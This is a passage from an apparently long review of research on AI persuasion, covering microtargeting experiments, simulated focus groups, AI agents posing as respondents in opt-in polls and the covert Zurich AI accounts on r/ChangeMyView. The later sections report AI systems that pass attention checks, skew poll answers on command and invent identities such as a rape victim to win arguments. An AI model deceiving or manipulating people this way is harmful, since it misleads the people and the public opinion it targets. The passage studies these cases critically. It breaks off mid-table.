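El and Zou's models wrote one message for all twenty personas. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can adapt to one simulated person in conversation. Its nearly 700 situations were debates from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their view, requests for psychological help, and everyday requests such as a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the person, using a profile that included personality and speaking style. Ten models, including DeepSeek-v3.2, tried to persuade this person over three rounds, and DeepSeek-v3.2 then scored the effect on a 9-point scale.

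Without the profile, the best model, GPT-5.1, averaged 5.8. Giving the persuaders the profile raised their scores by 18% on average. To test whether any extra text would have helped, Han and colleagues gave two of the persuaders the least similar profile in the database. DeepSeek's score barely changed (4.47 to 4.56) and Qwen3-8B's fell from 4.05 to 3.74. The persuaders therefore needed the right profile, or at least part of it, to improve. Han and colleagues also trained a small model to guess the profile from the conversation, which raised scores by about 9%.

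This is weaker evidence for tailoring than it looks, because the setup favors it. The persuader reads the same profile that the simulated client is instructed to follow, and real people follow a description of themselves less reliably. If the profile describes the client as practical and results-oriented, the client will respond to an appeal to results because it has been instructed to care about them.

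Han and colleagues checked their simulated clients against people by removing the last reply from real Reddit debates and having the client write it instead. When they compared two debates, only one of which had changed the original poster's mind, the simulated reply scored higher for that one about 67% of the time if the client had a profile and about 60% if it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. The personal information helped, but the simulation still predicted poorly who would change their mind.

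The researchers also had five people hold 50 conversations with one persuader, and simulated the same conversations using the people's descriptions of themselves. The average scores were similar (4.9 with people, 4.8 with simulated clients), but the rank correlation between individual conversations was only 0.45. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored these conversations too, so even with real people, the scores measured how persuaded they sounded to a model. Experiments that measure people's views before and after a tailored message are much better evidence of persuasion.

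### Simulated focus groups in campaigns

Political campaigns may already be using simpler versions of these methods. *AI is coming for polling, too*, by the polling firm GQR, predicted that AI polls would become more common in 2026. One attraction is that a campaign can run more bots to simulate a small congressional primary, where pollsters struggle to find enough people. GQR sells polls of real people, so it has a reason to stress the faults of AI polls, but its concern about voters who don't fit a pattern is reasonable. In 2024, some Arizonans voted for both Donald Trump and the Democratic Senate candidate Ruben Gallego, which a persona built from party loyalty would be unlikely to do.

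A focus group is a moderated discussion in which a few people react to a policy or advertisement. Campaigns use it to hear people's reasons and their wording, which a poll can't capture. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, set out when a political party could reasonably replace one with a simulation. Their decision matrix has three dimensions:

- Strategic purpose: whether the party wants to understand voters or to choose between options.
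- Deployment risk: how much harm a wrong answer could do, and whether the party could reverse the decision.
- Empirical grounding: how closely real data ties the simulated voters to actual ones.

In an interview with Karpas (2026), published in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Novelli said a party shouldn't use simulated groups to learn how people make sense of politics, because the simulations lack the silences, embarrassment and body language of a real discussion. Novelli said a party may use them to test a message or a position if the stakes are low, as in internal brainstorming, but shouldn't rely on them for a decision such as whether to join an alliance. *Fake Plastic Voters* recommends moving to a mixture of simulated and human groups, or to human groups alone, as the risk rises.

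Novelli ranks personas that a chatbot simply invents lowest for grounding, because they reproduce average behavior but not outliers, who often change other people's minds. Digital twins are the most accurate but raise legal problems and need a lot of computing. Novelli prefers a middle option, a synthetic population that matches the real distribution of characteristics without copying any individual.

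The evidence on accuracy supports the bottom of this ranking better than the top. In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, digital twins built from a full personal record were hardly more accurate than personas built from 14 demographic facts. Matching the simulated audience to the population's characteristics isn't enough, because it doesn't correct the model's errors about each kind of person. A party would learn more by checking whether the simulation correctly ranked messages the party had already tested on people.

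A simulated focus group also differs from the simulated experiments of Ashokkumar and colleagues because it asks for opinions of a message, while the experiments compared answers with and without the message. People can dislike an attack advertisement and still think less of its target afterwards. A party that picks the message its simulated voters praise may therefore miss the most persuasive one, even if real voters would have praised the same message.

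The model also produces fluent explanations for the simulated voters' reactions, which can make the results seem more trustworthy than they are. Bickley cites the scholars Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, who warn that AI can create "illusions of understanding". For example, a strategist might read that a simulated nurse in Ohio found a slogan condescending. The explanation may be plausible, but it isn't evidence that any real nurse in Ohio would agree.

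The matrix protects the party from bad decisions much more than it protects voters from the party. Testing fifty misleading slogans in an internal meeting is cheap and reversible, so the conditions on risk would allow it. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, told Karpas she also worries that simulated opinion could start to shape real opinion. Politicians help set the topics the public thinks about, so this could happen if they take their idea of public opinion from AI and repeat it back to voters.

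## Messages tailored to a person's group, tested on people

Simulated listeners' reactions are weak evidence that tailoring works on real people. Several teams have used language models to tailor messages to a person's group or traits, a practice called microtargeting in politics, and measured the effect on human participants. Their results look contradictory, partly because the teams compared the tailored messages with different baselines.

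### The right comparison

Suppose a model can write two messages in favor of a policy, and two equally large groups respond as follows, in points of added support:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Message B | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Correct tailoring sends message A to group 1 and message B to group 2, which adds 5.5 points on average. How much of that seems to come from tailoring depends on the alternative:

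| Alternative to tailoring | Its average effect | Apparent benefit of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 5.5 |
| A human writer's general message | 3 | 2.5 |
| Each group gets the other group's message | 3.5 | 2 |
| Everyone gets message A | 5 | 0.5 |

A campaign with access to the model could send message A to everybody, so tailoring adds only half a point. Comparing tailored messages with no message counts their whole effect as a benefit of tailoring, and comparing them with messages written by a person counts the model's writing skill as part of that benefit. Swapping the groups' messages is a useful extra check because it shows whether the personal data affected persuasion at all. But it exaggerates the benefit of tailoring, since a message meant for another group can do worse than a general one.

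Tailoring can also backfire if the model misjudges the groups. If it picks the right message for each group with probability q, the average effect is 3.5 + 2q points. Message A's effect is 5 points, so tailoring beats it only when q is above 0.75.

### Personality and debates

Most of the early positive results concerned psychological traits. In four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024), with 1,788 participants, personalized ChatGPT messages on topics including exercise, the environment and charity influenced people more than non-personalized ones, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested political advertisements tailored to personality. These were slightly more persuasive than generic ones, according to *On the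 Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) added pop-up warnings, and the targeted advertisements kept their advantage.

All of these studies rightly compared tailored messages with untailored ones. But personality is not a demographic group, and knowing only that a voter is an older Black woman doesn't reveal whether she is an extrovert.

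The best-known experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), had 900 Americans debate either one another or GPT-4 for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random. Some opponents, both human and AI, received six demographic facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows the odds of ending with higher agreement with the opponent, relative to debates with humans who had no personal data.

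| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it reflects both the personal data and GPT-4's general skill. The effect of the data alone is the ratio between the last two rows, 1.812/1.219, or 48.7% higher odds. The original article called this difference significant, with a P value of 0.04. In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported that a calculation error had produced this value. The correct P value is 0.07, and the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now write that this comparison alone cannot establish that personal data gave GPT-4 an advantage.

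An odds ratio of r means that one debater is more persuasive in r/(1 + r) of the pairs that don't tie. GPT-4 with personal data was therefore more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of such pairs, and more persuasive than GPT-4 without the data in about 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%. That interval is compatible with personal data giving anything from no benefit to a very large one, and 150 debates in each row of the table were too few for a much more precise estimate.

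Dalmiere and colleagues also mistook the 81.2% for the effect of personalization, and used it to decide how many people to recruit. In their experiment, 835 people read texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. Because every text written by a model was personalized, the result doesn't show what effect tailoring had.

### Single messages tailored to demographics

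Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made both of the comparisons that matter. Their web application inserted participants' answers about themselves into GPT-4's prompt, and GPT-4 wrote a 200-word political message on the spot. Some people got a message tailored to between one and nine of their real attributes, some got one tailored to wrong attributes, and some got the best general message. These are the effects in percentage points, compared with a control group:

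| Issue | Correctly tailored | General | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On NATO, messages tailored to a person's correct profile did 4.7 points better than messages tailored to a wrong one, but 2.8 points worse than the general message. Comparing only the two tailored versions would have made tailoring look successful.

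On average, the correctly tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than the general one, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.23). That P value implies an interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from this kind of tailoring but not a small one. Each extra attribute given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 and over than on younger people. Hackenburg and Margetts found no such difference by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. In six independent tests, at least one significant result would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time.

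They suggest three explanations. The strongest arguments for a policy may appeal to everybody. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may treat each group's members as too alike, which would make its messages stereotyped and off-putting. Simulated survey answers often have both faults. Comparing the messages can't show which explanation is right, because the results would look the same whether a group has no distinctive preferences or GPT-4 has misjudged them.

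In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts deny having concluded that personalization doesn't work. They had tested one model with one style of prompt and expected later experiments to find some advantage.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also used GPT-4 and found no clear benefit from tailoring. They ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on teachers' political views in the classroom, with 1,819. Participants read a generic message or a tailored one, or had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 in one of two styles. Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points with every approach. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points, but they could have missed a smaller benefit.

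Argyle and colleagues' analysis of GPT-4's texts offers a possible reason. The wording differed between the generic and tailored messages, but one-sentence summaries of the main argument were largely the same. They wanted this, so that differences in argument quality couldn't distort the comparison. But it also means that GPT-4 mostly gave different people the same argument in different words, whereas a skilled campaigner would sometimes choose a different argument.

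### Personal data and other ways to persuade

Only a very large experiment can detect a benefit of less than a point. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Most participants talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and the researchers randomly varied whether the model used the participant's personal data.

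The data went well beyond demographics. In one method, the prompt contained the person's initial attitude and their written reasons for it. In another, the researchers trained models on conversations that included this information plus nine other facts, such as age, party and trust in AI. The third method used the same data in a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which of several replies would change the person's mind most.

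Personal data added 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. So tailoring did help, but less than almost anything else the researchers tried:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
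| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personal data | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between them to post-training. The reward model had a much smaller effect on commercial models, about 0.6 points, but this was still larger than the effect of personal data.

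Models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, even if some were false. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of additional persuasion, so knowing the person's attitudes and reasons added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims. Telling GPT-4o to argue with facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. But telling a large Llama model to make information up did not make it any more persuasive, so the inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims.

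### True and false profiles

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, that varied the accuracy of the personal data used to tailor messages. Each participant saw six short social media posts for cancer charities and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were general, and others addressed either the reader's own type or the opposite type, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. For an older, right-leaning, religious man, the opposite type was young, left-leaning, non-religious women.

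In the first experiment, posts for the right type raised no more money than general ones, and posts for the wrong type raised less than posts for the right type. The second experiment did find a gain in donations:

| Second experiment | Right type | General | Wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus donated per post, all writers | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness rating, GPT-4.5's posts (1–7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
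| Persuasiveness rating, people's posts (1–7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

The gain of 2.6 percentage points is about a quarter of a cent per post. It was measured in real behavior, which makes it better evidence than a rating, but it combines posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people. GPT-4.5's posts were the ones that had shown no gain in the first experiment. The human writers were new, and this time they wrote for readers like themselves. They may well be responsible for the improvement, although Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4.5 and the human writers in how much tailoring helped.

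Tailoring a post to the right profile did not raise GPT-4.5's ratings above those for a general post, but tailoring it to the wrong profile lowered them by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. The wrong profiles were as inaccurate as possible, so a model's ordinary mistakes about a group would presumably lower ratings by less.

Tailoring replies to abusive comments can also backfire. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama 2 model different amounts of background and had it answer toxic comments on Reddit. Crowd workers found the replies more persuasive with some simple prompts that included the conversation and the user's earlier posts, but less persuasive with several other ways of adding context. Their ratings don't show whether the abusive users would have changed their behavior. In a field experiment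 by Bär and colleagues, which Cima and colleagues cite, generic warnings reduced later hateful posts, but replies adapted to the hateful post could increase toxicity.

In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 400 people had no clear preference between a model's advertisements and human experts' when both were tailored to the reader's personality (51.1% to 48.9%). When the advertisements instead used general techniques, such as appeals to authority, another 800 people preferred the model's by 59.1% to 40.9%. Both experiments compared the model with human writers, who may be better at tailoring than at general appeals, so the results don't show that general techniques persuade better than tailoring.

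In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued with 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets and sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. Participants moved towards the chatbot's view in 53% of conversations when it had this data and 26% when it did not. However, the chatbot was told to adapt to the person's state only when it had the data, so either the data or the instruction could have caused the difference. It also asked fewer questions when it had the data. Even if the effect is real, these measurements show how a person is reacting at that moment, which is information that no simulation of a demographic group could supply.

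### AI against champion debaters

Models can be very persuasive without tailoring their messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, which were told to argue by providing information, with several kinds of human persuader. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

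| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

AI's lead over the debaters is more than ten times the 0.43 points that personal data added in the 2025 experiments. The two figures come from different studies, but both measure change in agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale.

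AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from speed and volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

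AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the benefit of tailoring fades at the same rate, it would fall from 0.43 points to about 0.06.

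### How far groups differ in what persuades them

The largest estimated effect of using demographic data comes from the debates run by Salvi and colleagues. If it isn't due to chance, two features of the design may explain it. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of argument mattered a lot. Participants were also defending an assigned side, so their replies revealed little about their real opinions. In the 2025 conversations, people could say what they thought, and even a model without personal data could partly tailor its replies to that, which left less for personal data to add.

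A long message may also make tailoring unnecessary. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest one possible reason for AI's success: the more claims a message makes, the more likely people are to find an argument that suits them. In the example of two groups, this amounts to sending both messages to everyone. If that is right, personal data should matter most when messages have to be short. But tailoring didn't help in Hackenburg and Margetts's study, where messages were only 200 words long, which is some evidence against this. An experiment could test the idea by giving and withholding personal data at several message lengths.

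The kind of trait a message is tailored to probably matters too. Tailoring to personality, or to people's own stated reasons, has produced small but fairly consistent gains, while results for demographics alone are mixed. That makes sense if demographics are a weak guide to what a particular person thinks.

Differences in how researchers measured persuasion explain less. People's ratings of a message can overstate or understate the effect of tailoring. In the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, people who read a tailored message were slightly more likely to say it would persuade someone like them, but it didn't persuade them any better. In the second charity experiment, the tailored posts raised more money even though GPT-4.5's tailored posts were rated no better than its general ones.

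Tailoring helps only if different groups respond best to different messages. It isn't enough for one group to be easier to persuade than another. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean, for example, that half of the people would gain 0.86 points from a different message and the other half nothing. The true differences could be larger, because the models may often have chosen the wrong message.

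The 2026 experiments are further evidence that people respond in similar ways. AI's lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. Of 14 characteristics, only people's initial attitude and their knowledge of the issue clearly changed the size of that lead. One approach therefore worked in nearly every subgroup, but the results don't show whether another would have worked better in some of them.

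Hackenburg and Margetts report that Tappin and colleagues did find an advantage from tailoring messages to demographic and political attributes, but only on some issues. Some groups therefore differ in what persuades them on those issues. According to Argyle and colleagues, Tappin's team first tested its messages on people, then used machine learning to work out which ones suited which groups. GPT-4 had to infer the differences from a list of attributes, without such tests.

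## Simulated people passed off as real ones

In the experiments on tailoring, language models wrote messages for someone else to send. A manipulator can also use a model to invent the sender, such as a poll respondent or a forum user. Researchers who replace people with personas need answers that match a real group's, but an impostor may only need to seem believable to strangers, who often know little about the group it claims to belong to.

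### False respondents in online polls

Opt-in surveys let anyone sign up and usually pay a small reward for each questionnaire. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether a language model could pose as a respondent in these surveys. The test used a program built on OpenAI's o4-mini, with a new persona for each of 300 runs and characteristics drawn to match the US population. The program kept a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent.

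Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks, questions that survey researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. To save time, Westwood sent the questions straight to the model instead of running the program on live survey pages. The pass rate therefore shows that a model can answer these questions as an attentive person would, but not how often the whole program would get through a commercial survey unnoticed.

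The simulated respondents did not represent Americans accurately. None of the personas under 30 owned a home, while 94% of those over 65 did. Westwood also repeated an experiment on support for a military strike. Among people in an earlier study, support was 50% if the target was not a democracy and 41% if it was. Among the simulated respondents, it was 57% and 23%, so the effect was nearly four times as large. Researchers find the same faults in silicon samples, which have too little variety within groups and exaggerate treatment effects.

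Westwood aimed to produce completed questionnaires that a reasonable researcher would accept, and did not claim to match human distributions. Researchers mostly screen respondents one at a time, and one 25-year-old who rents isn't suspicious. The error becomes visible only when someone compares many false respondents with real ones, and in a real survey nobody knows which are which.

Deliberate manipulation requires even less knowledge of groups. When Westwood told the program to favor the Republican Party, the Republican share of answers to a question about the 2028 presidential election rose from 38% to 97%. The mix of party affiliations that the personas reported stayed about the same. The model only had to keep each persona's other answers believable, since it no longer had to predict how the persona would vote.

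Westwood then calculated, without inserting any into a real poll, how many such answers would have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have put the other candidate ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put that candidate's lead outside the margin of error.

The numbers are small mainly because the race was close. If a candidate leads by a share d of n respondents, the opponent needs just over n × d extra answers to take the lead, ignoring weighting. Among 1,600 people, erasing a one-point lead takes about 16 extra answers, and erasing a ten-point lead takes about 160. Subgroup estimates are easier to shift because they rest on fewer answers. If 100 young adults split 60 to 40, ten false answers for the trailing side cut the lead from 20 points to 9. In a sample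 of 1,000 with the same split, they would cut it only to 19.

### How common false respondents are

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than operating inside a managed panel, where a false member must build a credible history and get past checks that compare behavior across many surveys. Westwood didn't test this, so the objection is sound. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, but Westwood's draft says the code for generating the answers is available and only the scripts for submitting them are withheld. One of the objectors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

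The best evidence on how common the problem is comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 possible AI tests to 211 people in person, and kept the five that people rarely failed and AI agents often did. Then they ran the survey on seven platforms:

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
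|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk (Amazon's marketplace for small tasks) | 41.0% |

Some of these failures probably came from people at home who looked up answers or pasted text. The samples were also small (76 to 205 respondents per platform). But the flagged answers changed a result. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than the people tested in person did (2.33 against 0.86). Without the flagged answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer significant.

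Zhang and colleagues also tried agents with an expanded version of Westwood's prompt, and the tests caught every one that worked without human help. Only one agent evaded detection completely, and its designer knew the tests in advance. It cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so it is useless for earning money. Someone who wanted to distort a poll could afford it, since 52 answers at that price come to about $324, but getting 52 false accounts into the same poll would be much harder.

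A study by Prolific found fewer suspicious answers, flagging under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Its participants had high approval ratings, which may explain part of the difference. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate, noting that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not given outside researchers access to its detection tool.

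Many false respondents are people who lie for money. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analyzed a survey of 11,114 people that Pew ran in November 2024. About 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% made at least one of four almost certainly false claims. Only about 1% of the written answers looked AI-generated, but Mercer warns that subtler AI answers may have gone unnoticed, and the data is two years old. The answers from Westwood's program never included an impossible feat, so trap questions like these would probably not catch it.

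Bogus respondents were especially likely to claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want more people from those groups, so the claim gets respondents into more surveys. These respondents can be counted in the groups without knowing anything about how young or Hispanic adults think, for example by falsely answering "yes" to a question about ethnicity.

Removing suspicious respondents can make a poll less accurate. Before any screening, Pew's survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, when the actual result was 50% to 48% for Trump. Removing the people who failed the trap questions put Harris 3 points ahead, and an automated screening service put her 6 points ahead. Bogus respondents tend to say they voted for the winner, and this had partly cancelled the sample's Democratic lean. Matching respondents to voter records removed 64% of them, including many real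 people who had not wanted to give their name and address.

Surveys that choose participants at random are much safer from bots. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* estimates that someone whose five bot accounts each completed 200 opt-in surveys a day, at $1 per survey, could make $30,000 a month, while a member of Pew's panel, which recruits by mail, could make about $22.

### Contaminated surveys as training data and benchmarks

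False respondents also affect research on silicon samples, because researchers use human surveys to train simulators and to measure their accuracy. Suppose 60% of real people support a policy and a simulator says 80%. If models that behave like the simulator wrote a fifth of the answers in the survey used as a benchmark, that survey shows 64% support:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%.

The simulator's error is 20 points but appears to be 16. More generally, if a share c of the benchmark comes from such models, the measured error is (1 − c) times the real one. If c rises from 20% to 40%, the measured error falls from 16 points to 12, although the simulator has not improved.

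A new model trained on the survey would learn the wrong figure for support, 64%. Using the survey's answers to correct the simulator, as in prediction-powered inference, would give the same wrong figure.

False respondents won't always agree with the simulator, so the contamination could also make the simulator look worse than it is. But according to *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, language models' written answers are more alike and more positive than people's, especially in response to sensitive questions about social groups. If a survey contained many such answers, homogenization would be harder to detect because the supposedly human answers would also be too similar. The risk is greatest for young and Hispanic adults if bogus respondents continue to claim those identities.

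Several of the main benchmarks are well protected. *Public opinion trends in American society* points out that the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey draw fresh samples and that their face-to-face interviews leave almost no room for AI respondents. Pew's panel, the source of most of the training data in SubPOP, doesn't let people enroll themselves. Opt-in panel data is more exposed, but modest contamination would not hide a large error. If 6% of the answers came from models just like the simulator, a 15-point error would still appear as about 14 points.

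### Invented identities on Reddit

False respondents influence people only indirectly, through a poll's results, but in an experiment on Reddit, simulated people argued directly with real ones. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran covert AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million users. People post opinions there for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

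The accounts invented identities as well as arguments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers described their method and results in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

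- Generic: the model saw only the post.
- Personalized: it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community style: OpenAI's GPT-4o, with extra training on past comments that had earned deltas, wrote the reply.

For each post, the system generated 16 drafts, and another model, serving as a kind of simulated audience, chose among them in a knockout tournament.

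| Type of comment | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary users' comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers emphasize in the abstract that the AI comments succeeded three to six times as often as human ones. But they did not randomly assign people and AI to posts, so other differences could explain part of the gap. The AI wrote 16 drafts for every comment and could invent a relevant life story. The researchers checked whether replying quickly explained the advantage and report that it did not.

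The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because users had deleted the rest. If users' decisions to delete posts depended on how the discussion went, the success rates could be too high or too low. A delta is also a public acknowledgement on a forum that encourages people to give them, and the abstract reports no later check on whether the change of mind lasted. The researchers decided not to publish the study, so readers cannot examine these problems in a full paper.

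The experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of tailoring. The personalized comments did 1.2 points better than the generic ones. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so tailoring could have helped considerably or done harm. The abstract also doesn't report how often the guesses about people's traits were right.

The experiment's most relevant result for simulation is that the community-style model performed poorly. Training on the forum's successful comments should have made its replies more typical of the forum, but they earned about half as many deltas as generic replies. The other two conditions used a mixture of models, so the comparison isn't clean, but replies clearly didn't need to sound like a typical successful member to earn deltas.

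Moderators later released an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a Llama model to classify 1,532 of them. By its labels, 43% claimed an identity for the writer and 46% "targeted" one. The second figure probably overstates how often the accounts used a person's own traits. One published example counts the word "teenagers" in a general discussion of mental health as targeting. The archive also doesn't record which condition each comment belonged to, so nobody can use it to test whether invented identities earned more deltas.

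The AI comments differed from what people usually write on the forum. About 75% cited outside sources, whereas earlier research on the same forum found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. Some disagreement appeared in 93% of the AI comments, whereas the earlier research found agreement and disagreement about equally common. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare AI and human comments from the same threads, so different topics may explain some of the contrast.

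According to the abstract, users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Each user saw only one or a few of them, so the accounts could differ from real members on average without arousing suspicion. Nobody knows how well the invented identities matched real people's views, and the forum had no way to check. A caricature could mislead readers about a group even if it persuaded nobody on the topic under discussion.

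A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the study (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Retraction Watch also quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and said they had reviewed every comment for harm. The ethics commission at the researchers' university formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was contacting the university and the researchers with formal legal demands, according to 404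 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### Influence operations

Covert political campaigns have used similar methods. Jaidka and Ahmed mention reports of operators who used language models to write comments and create fake personas, though some of these efforts attracted little attention. They cite a 2024 Reuters story about OpenAI stopping five attempts to use its models for deceptive activity. This is good evidence that people have tried to build such operations, but it doesn't show whether they changed anyone's opinion.

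The size of an operation is a poor guide to its effect, because people may never read what its personas post. Even attention is only weak evidence of persuasion. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, but users can upvote a comment because they already agree with it.

Polls are another possible target. Westwood notes that the CIA has used polls to manipulate foreign elections and suspects that other intelligence services do the same, but he gives no example of a government using AI respondents. Zhang and colleagues don't identify one in their October 2026 findings either. In a commentary on that study, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) describe the people behind the agents as survey participants trying to earn a few dollars.

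### Predicting a real user's replies

A persona for a whole group can be vague, but imitating a particular person gives researchers something definite to check. Schwager, Münker and colleagues tested whether models could predict how real users would reply to a post or news article in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (February 2026). They used three open models with about 8 billion parameters each and data in English, German and Luxembourgish.

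Some versions of the prompt contained up to 29 of the user's past replies, along with the posts they answered. Others contained a biography that a larger model had written from those replies, or both. The researchers also trained the models on replies by 3,800 other users in each language, then tested them on 650 new users. They turned the predicted and real replies into vectors and measured the distance between them, where 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the maximum. These are the results for Llama 3.1 in English:

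| What the model had | Distance before training | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the post | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| The post and a biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
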